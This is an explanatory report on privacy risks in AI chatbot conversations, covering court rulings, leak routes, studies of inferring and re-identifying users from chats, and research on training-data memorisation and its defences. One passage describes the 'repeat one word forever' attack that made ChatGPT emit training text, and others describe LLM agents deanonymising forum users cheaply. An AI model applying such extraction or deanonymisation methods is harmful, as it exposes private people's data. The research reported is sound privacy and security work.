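In the other case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a discrimination suit against her employer. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti ruled that her queries and the answers were protected as work product, which is material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. This protection is harder to lose than lawyer-client privilege, because sharing a draft with a third party usually doesn't end it unless the opponent is likely to get the draft.

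The rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because Warner was doing her own legal work, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without their direction. Still, Rakoff also rejected work-product protection, and neither decision binds other courts. Lawyers have responded by telling clients not to treat chatbots as confidants, according to a Reuters article reprinted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026).

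Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a broader "AI privilege" in June 2025, saying that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The best argument for this is that people already use assistants that way, especially if they cannot afford a professional. A patient who fears that her questions will end up in court may not ask them. Under the present rules, someone who discusses a case with a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer lacks the confidentiality a lawyer would provide and may be creating evidence for the other side.

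There are also substantial arguments against a broad privilege. Lawyers and doctors can lose their licences for breaking their professional duties, but an AI provider has no equivalent duty, and its terms may allow staff to read the chat. People also use assistants for almost everything, so a privilege covering every conversation would hide far more evidence than one covering legal advice. Under such a privilege, prosecutors could have lost strong evidence in the Zhou case. ABC17 News quotes a cybersecurity expert who calls such chats a "treasure trove" for the police, because suspects ask very direct questions when they think nobody will see them.

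Providers could also benefit from a legal privilege covering every chat. Such a privilege could have let OpenAI withhold the logs in the copyright case, which are evidence about its product as well as its users. OpenAI's privacy arguments may be sincere, but a court would have reason to ask whether the privilege belonged to the user or was protecting the company.

A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It could cover conversations in which someone seeks legal or medical help, with exceptions for planned crimes and serious threats. It could also require providers to keep those conversations confidential. Courts would still have to decide which parts of a long chat on several topics qualified. Such a rule might not have helped R.K.C., because people who sue over their mental health often give up the privilege for conversations with their therapists.

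### How the routes compare

The available counts use different units, so they show only the rough scale of each route.

| Route | Known scale | What the outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Share links | Over 370,000 Grok chats; 102,627 from three other assistants | Full text, including any names in it |
| Exposed database | Over a million DeepSeek log entries | Full text of some chats, with technical records |
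| Browser extensions | Nearly 9 million users in two cases | Full text, as the user sees it |
| Network traffic | No known victims | A guess at the topic, linked to a network connection |
| Connected tools | No known victims in the Copilot case | Whatever the assistant can open |
| Copyright orders | 20 million, 88 million and 8.2 million chats | Text under court restrictions, with identifying details removed from OpenAI's logs |
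| Cases about the user | 12 public cases in two years; over 80 OpenAI accounts in six months | Full text, linked to a named person |

The copyright orders cover by far the most conversations, but they are unlikely to do a given user much harm unless the text identifies her and someone misuses it. A criminal case or a lawsuit affects far fewer people but can harm each of them much more, because whoever reads the conversations knows who the user is and is looking for something to use against them.

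Browser extensions can expose large numbers of conversations in full, unredacted form, without a judge deciding who may read them. They are also among the easiest risks for a user to remove. The employee with the clinic letter would probably benefit more from checking which extensions can read her browser pages than from worrying about the Times's lawyers.

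## What can be inferred after names are removed

OpenAI removed identifying details, such as names and phone numbers, from users' chats before handing them to the news publishers. A reader can still learn a good deal about the users from what remains.

Attribute inference means working out an unstated fact about a writer, such as age or country. Re-identification means linking the text to the person who wrote it. Someone who works out that a writer is a young woman in Lagos has inferred three attributes but doesn't know who she is, because many people fit that description. The inference can still harm her, for example if a company acts on it, and it narrows the search for anyone trying to identify her.

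### How ordinary details narrow the field

Suppose a user sends an assistant this invented message:

> Abeg, help me tell my principal I can't teach my SS3 physics class this week. The pain in my hips is back since harmattan started, and the clinic wants 60,000 naira.

"Abeg" is Nigerian Pidgin for "please", the naira is Nigeria's currency, and SS3 is the last year of secondary school there. The harmattan is a dry, dusty seasonal wind. Hip pain that returns with the weather can be a sign of sickle-cell disease, which the writer never mentions.

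Imagine that the assistant has 10 million users and that 4% of them live in Nigeria. One in 500 of those teaches physics to final-year pupils, and one in 50 of these teachers has recurring hip pain. The number of users who fit is then:

10,000,000 × 0.04 × 1/500 × 1/50 = 16

If another message mentions Lagos, and one in eight of the 16 people lives there, two remain. Each fraction has to apply to the people still on the list. For example, "abeg" and "naira" both suggest Nigeria, so the second clue removes hardly anyone after the first.

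*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that general-purpose language models could make such inferences. Earlier software mostly guessed an author's age or gender. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling 520 Reddit profiles by hand for eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status. The best model's first guess matched their labels about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Models could still infer many attributes from text that anonymisation software had processed.

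The 85% measures agreement with labels that careful human readers assigned and the Reddit users never confirmed. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details.

### What a model guessed from filtered ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella could check accuracy better because the people who donated their ChatGPT histories also reported their age, gender and country. The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to find and remove messages in which donors described themselves, such as "I am 25" or "As a mother". They also excluded people with very short histories, leaving 1,057 donors. The same model then guessed each donor's age, gender and country from the remaining messages.

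They scored the guesses with a measure called weighted F1. F1 combines precision (how often a label is right) with recall (how much of the group the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score was about 0.61 for women, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.50, and 0.84 for men. Averaging these scores by group size, with 360 women and 697 men, gives a weighted F1 of 0.76.

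| Attribute | Weighted F1 | Donors guessed correctly | Correct if the model always named the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 52% | 40% |

The country result is strong, though 0.86 slightly overstates the model's performance. When the model wrongly placed a Pakistani donor in the United States, the error lowered recall for Pakistan but did not lower precision for any of the four countries in the study. The gains for gender and age are much smaller. A simpler program using word counts and writing style scored 0.48 for age, almost as high as the language model.

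The errors were also uneven. Of the 360 women, the model classified half correctly and 165 (46%) as men, and gave no usable answer for the rest. It classified only 56 of the 697 men (8%) as women. It put none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations to see why. The model tended to treat coding and finance as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American, and an interest in modern software as young. A model's explanation doesn't always match what produced its answer, but the mistakes fit this pattern. Of the 200 donors whose country it got wrong, it placed 113 in the United States or Britain.

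The filter covered only direct statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. It left in currencies, local slang and the language itself, so a chat history in Portuguese still pointed to Brazil. Whether place names were removed is less clear. Zaman and Garimella write in some passages that software removed them, but in their method they describe that software as only counting names, and only in English messages. If place names stayed in, part of the country score comes from people mentioning where they live.

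Giving the model more text did not help much. It guessed gender correctly for 73% of donors from the first 5% of each history, and for 76% from the full history. Part of that early accuracy comes from its tendency to guess "male", which is right for most donors however little text it has read. For Brazilians, accuracy on country fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it.

For 212 Indian donors who shared their ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories, the ChatGPT histories gave the best guesses about age, education and voting preference, but searches gave better guesses about gender, religion and income.

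### Mental-health conversations

People discussing their mental health may reveal more in a single conversation. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this with synthetic dialogues in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They drew 240 profiles from a US health survey, divided equally among people with low, moderate and serious distress. Claude played each person, instructed to keep personal details private by default, while GPT-5.4 played a chatbot that couldn't see the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript as an outsider and made up to three guesses about each of 21 attributes. Because the dialogues were synthetic, the researchers could check every guess without exposing real patients.

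On average, its first guesses recovered 33% of a profile, or about seven attributes. Counting all three guesses raised this to 41%. The second figure is inflated because distress level had only three possible values, so three guesses could cover them all. Both figures include facts the simulated person stated outright, so they measure what a reader could learn from the transcript, not inference alone.

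Longer conversations revealed slightly more, but length explained only about 4% of the variation. Distress made no measurable difference, though this may not hold for real people, because the simulated users' emotions fluctuated far less than those of clients in real counselling transcripts.

The simulated users and the real clients each revealed about nine attributes, but not the same ones. Depression severity came up in 86% of the synthetic dialogues and 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex was apparent in 25% of the synthetic dialogues and 86% of the real ones. Wang and colleagues therefore probably overestimate how much such chats reveal about mental health and underestimate how much they reveal about who is speaking.

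In the most revealing dialogue, the model recovered 15 attributes. They described a married 43-year-old mother who worked in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year. A colleague might recognise her from these details even without her name.

### From a description to a name

To identify a stranger from a description, someone has to match it to another source, such as a staff page or a professional profile. Skilled investigators have always been able to do this by hand. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could do it automatically.

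Researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and usernames, they gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile.

In a larger test, researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised each account, and software picked the 100 summaries closest in meaning to each LinkedIn profile. Other models chose the most likely match and rated their confidence in it. With the confidence cutoff set so that 99% of the accepted matches were right, the system correctly matched 45% of the profiles. An older method, adapted from one that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, matched 0.1%.

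People who wrote more were easier to find. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Ninety percent of its matches were right.

In most of these tests, everyone had a match. A real set of chats would include many people with no matching public profile, and false matches for them would outnumber the correct ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9% of those matches with 90% precision. But they tested only about 5,000 people without a match, and a single false match among them would lower the estimated precision to about 4%.

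### How far this applies to private chats

An attacker can read forum posts freely but has to obtain private chats first, for example through a breach or a data release. The Hacker News users were also unusually easy to identify. They had linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to hide details of their careers. But people may tell an assistant things they would never post on a forum.

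The closest evidence comes from 1,250 interviews that Anthropic's AI interviewer held with professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic published the interviews with some details removed. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and judged that they had found nine. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews, and accepted a match only if repeated searches mostly led to the same person. They found 43 matches (3.4%), and the rate was higher among scientists than among other workers. Nobody has confirmed the identities in either study.

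The 3.4% figure is probably a better guide to ordinary chats than the 67% from Hacker News. But the interviewer asked people to describe their work, and many of the useful search terms came from their first answers. A request for a recipe reveals much less than these interviews did, though a year of conversations could reveal much more.

Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, so that they could check the models' guesses against known identities. The best models identified 47% to 48% of them. Wen and Li then masked names and other labelled entities in 143 interviews, all chosen because at least one model had already identified the person. At least one of the twelve model set-ups still identified the person in 85.3% of these. Masking therefore did little to protect people who were already identifiable, but the figure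 doesn't measure how many people are identifiable. Confident answers correctly named about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's employer, subject and publications together point to one person.

Someone who already knows the writer can more easily recognise an anonymised conversation. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) gave a search program three reworded facts from each of a set of real WildChat conversations. The program picked out the right conversation 82% of the time after a commercial tool had removed personal details, and 65% of the time after a language model had anonymised the text more thoroughly. Because the facts came from the chats themselves, the results show what a friend or employer who knew such facts might manage, rather than a stranger.

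### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess about a writer may hide her identity but can still harm her. Zaman and Garimella warn that companies could use inferred traits to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. If they did, women in technical work and older users would often end up in the wrong group, with little chance to correct the mistake because they would never see the guess.

Re-identification errors can harm someone who had nothing to do with the chat. When the right name appeared in the search results of Wen and Li's models but a model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. If the text were a conversation about addiction or an affair, that person might have to prove they hadn't written it.

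An attacker can reduce these errors by keeping only the answers in which a model expresses high confidence. For the six strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of such answers were right. Across all set-ups, however, only 48% of the high-confidence answers about actors were right, so the reliability of these answers can vary greatly depending on whom they are about.

### Whether de-identified chats are still personal data

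Many researchers conclude that chats remain personal data after de-identification, the removal of identifying details. They argue that the legal definition of personal data covers people who could be identified, even if no one has identified them yet, and that a chat without names can still contain enough to identify the writer.

Some of the evidence does not adequately support the claim that writers remain identifiable after their names are removed. Zaman and Garimella call anonymised chat data an "illusion", but their model inferred only broad traits, with varying success. These were country, gender and age bracket, and for the Indian donors also religion, education, income and voting preference. Knowing that a donor is a Brazilian man of about 30 does not identify him. Zaman and Garimella's filter also left in clues that a more careful one would remove.

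The matches made by Wen and Li and by Lermen and colleagues support the claim more directly, but only for some people. A request to convert a recipe to metric units doesn't identify anyone. But a company holding millions of chats cannot easily tell which writers are identifiable, because that depends on what else is public about them, now or later.

The main reply is that identification must be realistic, not merely possible. Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's main privacy law, uses this standard and lists cost and time among the relevant factors. But at $1 to $4 per profile, cost no longer protects a person whom someone has a reason to identify. It still limits indiscriminate searches, because investigating each of the 20 million chats in the copyright case separately would cost at least $20 million. An attacker could reduce that cost by using a cheaper model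 to pick out the promising chats first.

AI providers can also train their models to refuse such requests. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model then gave no name, its search had already found the correct one. People can also run open models without a provider's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues note that each step of their method looks like harmless summarising or ranking.

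Access controls offer stronger protection. A researcher who has signed an agreement not to identify anyone, and who can read the chats only on a secure computer without web access, is much less likely to identify a writer. Zaman and Garimella recommend such measures. These controls don't fully prevent identification. Three open models named 15% to 28% of Wen and Li's subjects without searching the web, though these were people with a public presence. The controls also stop working once a copy of the chats leaks.

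A company could avoid sharing real chats by generating artificial ones with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. When Xin and colleagues tried this, even the weakest privacy setting they tested reduced the text's coherence from 3.28 to 1.86 on a five-point scale. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, so newer models may do better.

The argument is therefore convincing for long histories and for chats that describe an unusual job or illness, but weak for short, generic requests. Access controls make identification less likely, but they protect personal data without making it anonymous. Companies can lower the risk further by sharing single conversations instead of whole histories, so a reader cannot combine clues from different months.

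If someone removed every name and number from the employee's clinic letter, a stranger probably could not tell whose it was, but her manager, who knows which two weeks she was away, could recognise it from the dates.

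## Whether a model memorises what users tell it

The leaks described so far all start from something the provider stores or sends, such as a chat, a saved note or a stream of encrypted data. If the provider trains a model on the employee's chat, a stranger might be able to extract part of her clinic letter from the model, even after the provider has deleted every copy of the chat.

### From a chat to a stranger

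Four things have to happen first. The provider has to select the chat for training, the personal details have to survive its filters, training has to store them in the model's weights, and someone has to write a prompt that brings them out. The probability of a leak is the product of these steps, each one given the steps before it:

P(leak) = P(selected) × P(survives filtering) × P(memorised) × P(elicited)

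The employee controls only the first term, which should be zero if she opts out of training before sending the letter and never rates a reply. If she does not opt out, outsiders cannot tell whether the provider trained on her chat.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well filtering works. OpenAI does not say how much personal information remains in its training data after filtering, and WildChat's filter missed a programmer's name and email address.

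Much more is known about memorisation and elicitation, because researchers can train their own models on text they choose.

### Extraction, membership inference and exposure

Verbatim extraction means getting a model to output a passage of its training data word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, call a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. They exclude trick prompts such as "repeat the following sentence", because these would make every string extractable. They also count the training documents that contain the string, because it is worse for a model to reveal text from a single document than text found on thousands of web pages.

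Membership inference is an attack that tests only whether a particular text was in the training data. The attacker must already have the text, so the attack reveals none of its wording, but it can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on letters from its depression clinic, confirming that a patient's letter was in the data would reveal her diagnosis. These attacks usually rely on the model giving a higher probability to text it trained on. Researchers score them by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

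Exposure measures how far training has raised a secret above its alternatives. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced it along with a testing method. They add an invented secret, called a canary, to the training data. After training, they rank every possible value of the secret by the probability the model gives it, and calculate:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

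A nine-digit number has 10⁹ possible values, so its maximum exposure is log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9, which it reaches if the true number ranks first. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − log₂(1,000), or about 19.9. If it ranks halfway down the list, where chance would put it on average, its exposure is 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

Ordinary users may not come across a secret even when its exposure is high. In one test, the planted sentence was "The random number is 281265017". The trained model ranked that number first, at about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the most likely first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who let the model finish the sentence would have got a different number. An attacker with access to the model's probabilities could find a fully memorised number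 with about 100,000 queries, instead of trying all one billion possibilities.

### From planted secrets to ChatGPT

*The Secret Sharer* also tested real secrets. The researchers trained a separate small model on the emails of each of several employees at Enron, an energy company whose staff emails had been made public by a US regulator. Those employees' emails contained ten credit card and social security numbers, and the search recovered three.

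The same team got a very different result from Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the mail of millions of users. The researchers planted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences. The model showed no measurable memorisation of the rarest ones. Even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only about 10, far too low for extraction. A secret in a few megabytes of one person's mail affected the model much more than the same kind of secret among a billion sequences.

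By 2020, researchers could extract training text from a general-purpose model without planting anything in its training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages that the model gave suspiciously high probabilities. More than 600 were verbatim training text. One passage gave a person's name, home address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the extracted strings came from a single web page, but GPT-2 still saw them more than once, because OpenAI had gone through the training data about 12 times and a page can contain the same string repeatedly.

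*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) then identified three factors that increase how much text a model repeats from its training data: a larger model, more copies of the text in that data, and a longer prompt from the original passage. The effect of prompt length is a reason to worry about people who already know part of a document. Someone with the first page of the clinic letter could write a much better prompt for the second page than a stranger could.

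*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attack on a deployed chatbot. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes stopped and produced unrelated text, including passages from its training data. The researchers suspect that the repetition acted like the marker that separates documents in training, so the model began a new document. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained real people's data.

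Nasr and colleagues confirmed the passages by finding them in large collections of web text, so the passages were already public. *Privacy in the Era of Large Language Models* (More, 2025) nevertheless describes this as the extraction of private training data. Nasr and colleagues attributed the memorisation to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web pages and other documents, because two versions of the model, probably fine-tuned differently, had memorised the same passages.

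The attack also showed that a model can fail to reproduce text it has memorised. The researchers took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already output and prompted it with the text before the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%. Fine-tuning had made ChatGPT less likely to continue a document, but had left the passages in its weights.

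More et al. found that attackers could recover personal information at 1.5 times the rate of earlier attacks by combining several prompts, model sizes and snapshots from different points in training. This mainly affects open models, since providers of closed models can keep their snapshots private.

### A letter seen once

A company's contact details may appear on thousands of web pages, whereas the clinic letter might appear in the training data once. The best evidence on the effect of this difference comes from *Hubble* (2025), in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of open models with and without a set of inserted texts. They chose at random which texts to insert and how many times, so they could separate the effect of repetition from that of wording.

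The table gives the best AUC from four membership inference methods on the largest model tested, which had 8 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | Invented biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The attacks did little better than guessing when the training data held one copy, but were almost always right when it held 64. The same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Larger models, however, memorised more from fewer copies, so a commercial model's size raises the risk that it memorises what a user tells it, while the amount of other training data lowers that risk.

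By a rough calculation, a model has very little room to store an average text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with one such model, it could store an average of 0.0019 bits per token. The 570 tokens of the clinic letter would get about 1.1 bits, enough to record the answer to one yes-or-no question, while a nine-digit patient number takes about 30 bits to store.

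Models do not divide their capacity equally among texts, though, and a few unusual texts may take far more than the average share. By this calculation, a model is unlikely to memorise most of the chats it trains on, but it could still memorise a particular one.

Stronger attacks have not been much better at detecting whether the average text was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to compare how models behave with and without each text. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained it with two passes through half as much data. They found no correlation between how easily an attack detected a text and how easily they could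 extract it, so a low AUC does not prove that extraction will fail.

The same information may also appear in training more than once. The employee might paste the letter into three conversations, or mention her depression in dozens of them in different words. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the missing personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger model was even better at answering from a name alone, which fits the finding by O'Neill and colleagues that models learn facts better from varied examples.

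### Training on conversations

The way a provider trains on a chat also matters. In pretraining, the model practises predicting every token of a document, so it would practise predicting the letter. In a common form of fine-tuning, it sees the user's message but practises predicting only the assistant's reply. If x is the message, together with the provider's instructions, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the reply, training reduces this quantity:

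loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The letter is part of x. It affects the predictions, but the model gets no direct practice in reproducing it.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested what this does to secrets in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned an open model with 20 billion parameters on about 10,000 banking queries. Each of 64 invented customers had a four-digit code, which every reply to that customer had to include. The customer's message also showed the code in one version of the training data, but had it blacked out in another. The researchers then hid the code from the trained models and measured its exposure, which could reach at most 13.3.

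The code's median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when it had been visible in the message, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances when it had been blacked out. The model had to link a blacked-out code to the customer to succeed, whereas it could simply copy a visible one. When the researchers put a different code in the message, the model copied the new one every time.

This is fairly good news for someone who includes a letter in her message and asks for a sick-leave email. The reply repeats her name and dates, but the letter already contains them, so training mostly teaches the model to copy. A diagnosis that appears only in the letter is not part of the reply, but that does not make it safe. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) treats personal data that appears only in the input as a separate risk and studies how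 that risk varies with repetition, model size, language and task.

The result also suggests that careless filtering could increase memorisation. If a provider's filter removes a patient number from the user's message but misses it in the assistant's reply, the model has to predict the number without having it in the context, which is the condition that produced the strongest memorisation. Something similar could happen with ChatGPT's health feature, since OpenAI excludes the synced records from training but not the conversations about them. If it removed the record from a training example but kept a reply quoting the user's blood sugar results, the model would have to predict those results without their source. OpenAI has not published how it prepares these conversations, so this risk is unconfirmed and would need testing.

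Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the same secret can look safe in one test and exposed in another. Blacked-out codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but their median reached the maximum when the training data also included canaries that appeared more often. The effect of timing depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Codes that appeared late in training were much more exposed than early ones when the rate was constant, but were the least exposed when it fell over time. The advice from Wei and colleagues to put sensitive data early in training may therefore not suit every training schedule.

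Training on dialogue can also repeat personal data. If a developer makes each turn of a conversation into a training example that includes everything said before it, a name given in the first message of a ten-turn chat appears in ten examples. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies an attack that extracts training data from bots that handle jobs such as bookings. Up to 67% of the single values the attack produced, such as names, were real training data, compared with at most 26% of complete sets of booking details. These percentages are shares of the attack's output, not of customers whose data was exposed.

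Companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents may face a greater risk than the calculation for large models suggests. They often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per adapter parameter for one model. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could store 2.5 megabytes, roughly the plain text of 1,250 clinic letters. A company with a few thousand letters would be training on far less text than the 15 trillion tokens used for a large model, so each letter would be a much larger share of the training data.

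Some models are trained directly on patients' health records, often to predict what will happen to a patient next. Both *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) and *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) address how to test these models for memorisation. The same rare diagnosis may recur at every visit in one patient's history, so removing duplicate records would not remove the repetition. Test results for these models are weak evidence of how much a general assistant memorises, because the assistant learns from different data in a different format.

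### What outsiders cannot test

None of these studies extracted an ordinary user's private chat from a commercial assistant. The text that Nasr and colleagues got from ChatGPT was on the public web, and the Enron numbers came from small models the researchers trained themselves.

This is only weak evidence that it cannot happen, because such a leak would be hard to recognise. Nasr and colleagues could confirm that a passage was memorised only if they found another copy. If ChatGPT had produced a paragraph from the clinic letter, they would have found no match on the web and could not have told it from an invention. About 14% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information failed their check. ChatGPT may have invented those details or reproduced them from a source the researchers did not have.

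The employee could test the model by typing the start of her letter and asking it to continue. She would learn little if it failed, because ChatGPT failed the same kind of test on most of the passages it had certainly memorised. If it produced "I am writing to confirm that the above patient", that would prove nothing, because many clinic letters contain those words. If it produced a long patient number from the letter, that would be much better evidence of memorisation, provided the number was not in her prompt or in the product's saved notes about her.

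Outsiders cannot easily use the strongest membership tests on a commercial model. They would have to train many similar models on similar data and obtain the probabilities behind the answers, which a chat window does not show.

Providers can test for this much better because they know what they trained on, have the model as it was before fine-tuning, and can plant canaries. Google has published memorisation tests for several of its models, including one with canaries for PaLM 2, as Schwarzschild and colleagues note. A provider that trains on chats could publish a similar test, placing the canaries where users' real secrets appear and keeping its usual filters on.

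### Filters, deduplication and unlearning

The most direct way for a developer to prevent memorisation is to remove personal data before training. *The Secret Sharer* recommends doing this at every opportunity but warns that lists of forbidden patterns miss data that is in an unfamiliar format or contains typing errors. The researchers also trained two models on different halves of the data and removed sentences to which the two gave very different probabilities, because only a model trained on a secret should give it a high probability. This filter still missed some secrets, and it would fail on any secret that appeared in both halves.

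Deduplication, which removes repeated text, can reduce memorisation up to tenfold and also improve the model, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research. It works less well when the copies are not identical. Nasr and colleagues found that deduplication had only slightly reduced the extractable text in one family of open models, because the method was too coarse. Software that removes only identical documents would keep forty different chats that mention the same woman's depression.

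An output filter blocks any answer that matches protected text, without changing the model's weights. This can stop exact copying, but the survey reports that a model prevented from copying word for word becomes more likely to produce a slightly altered version. That may be an improvement if the text is a poem, but a paraphrased diagnosis reveals just as much as the original. The filter also needs something to compare answers with, so to protect a deleted chat, the provider would have to keep some record of its contents.

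Unlearning is meant to remove particular data from a model after training. Retraining from scratch without the data would do this reliably, but doing so for every request is too expensive for a large model. Wei and colleagues tested three cheaper methods on biographies and book passages that had each appeared 256 times in training. They used each method to try to remove half of the texts and checked whether the model kept the other half. No method succeeded at both. All three weakened the model's memory of the texts to be removed, but they also damaged its memory of similar texts and some of its other knowledge.

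A provider asked to make its model forget a user may therefore be unable to do so precisely. The texts in this test were unusually well memorised, and a model may have memorised little of a letter that appeared only once in its training data. In that case, however, the provider would also have trouble showing that the removal had worked.

### Differential privacy

Developers can also apply differential privacy to training itself, which protects a record whether or not anyone has recognised it as sensitive. Let D be a training set that includes the clinic letter and D′ the same set without it. Training involves chance, so a method M could produce many different models from either set. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

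Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. S could be, for example, all the models that reveal the employee's patient number to a certain attacker. Under the inequality, including her letter can make this outcome only slightly more likely. A smaller ε gives a stricter limit, and δ is a very small extra allowance.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples. They calculate the adjustment each example would make to the weights, shrink any that exceed a fixed size, add them up, and add random noise to the total. The noise hides the effect of a single letter but not the patterns that many examples share.

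In *The Secret Sharer*, this reduced memorisation more than the mathematics guaranteed. An ordinary model fully memorised a planted number, with an estimated exposure of 31. Every model trained with this kind of noise and the same optimiser had an exposure of 3.2 or less, including some with so little noise that ε was in the hundreds of millions and the formal guarantee was meaningless. The best private model's prediction error was only about 10% higher than the ordinary model's, though training took 10 to 100 times as long.

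Google has since applied the method to a much larger model, VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters and was released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each step. The total was roughly 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, for a model that is very small by current standards. The large batches are necessary because the noise has less effect when it is spread over more examples.

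With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a nine-digit patient number from a model that never saw it. If the number appears in one training sequence, the guarantee limits the attacker's chance to about 7.5 in a billion. The limit is much weaker for facts that are easy to guess. If an attacker would be right about a diagnosis 10% of the time using a model that never saw it, the guarantee allows a success rate of up to 74% with a model that did.

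Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, exactly or nearly so. It never did, whereas every earlier Gemma model tested had repeated some of its training data.

Differential privacy reduces what the model knows and can do. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2 from 2019. The last row, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), gives an average score for the factual accuracy of text the models wrote about science.

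| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Factual accuracy of science text | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

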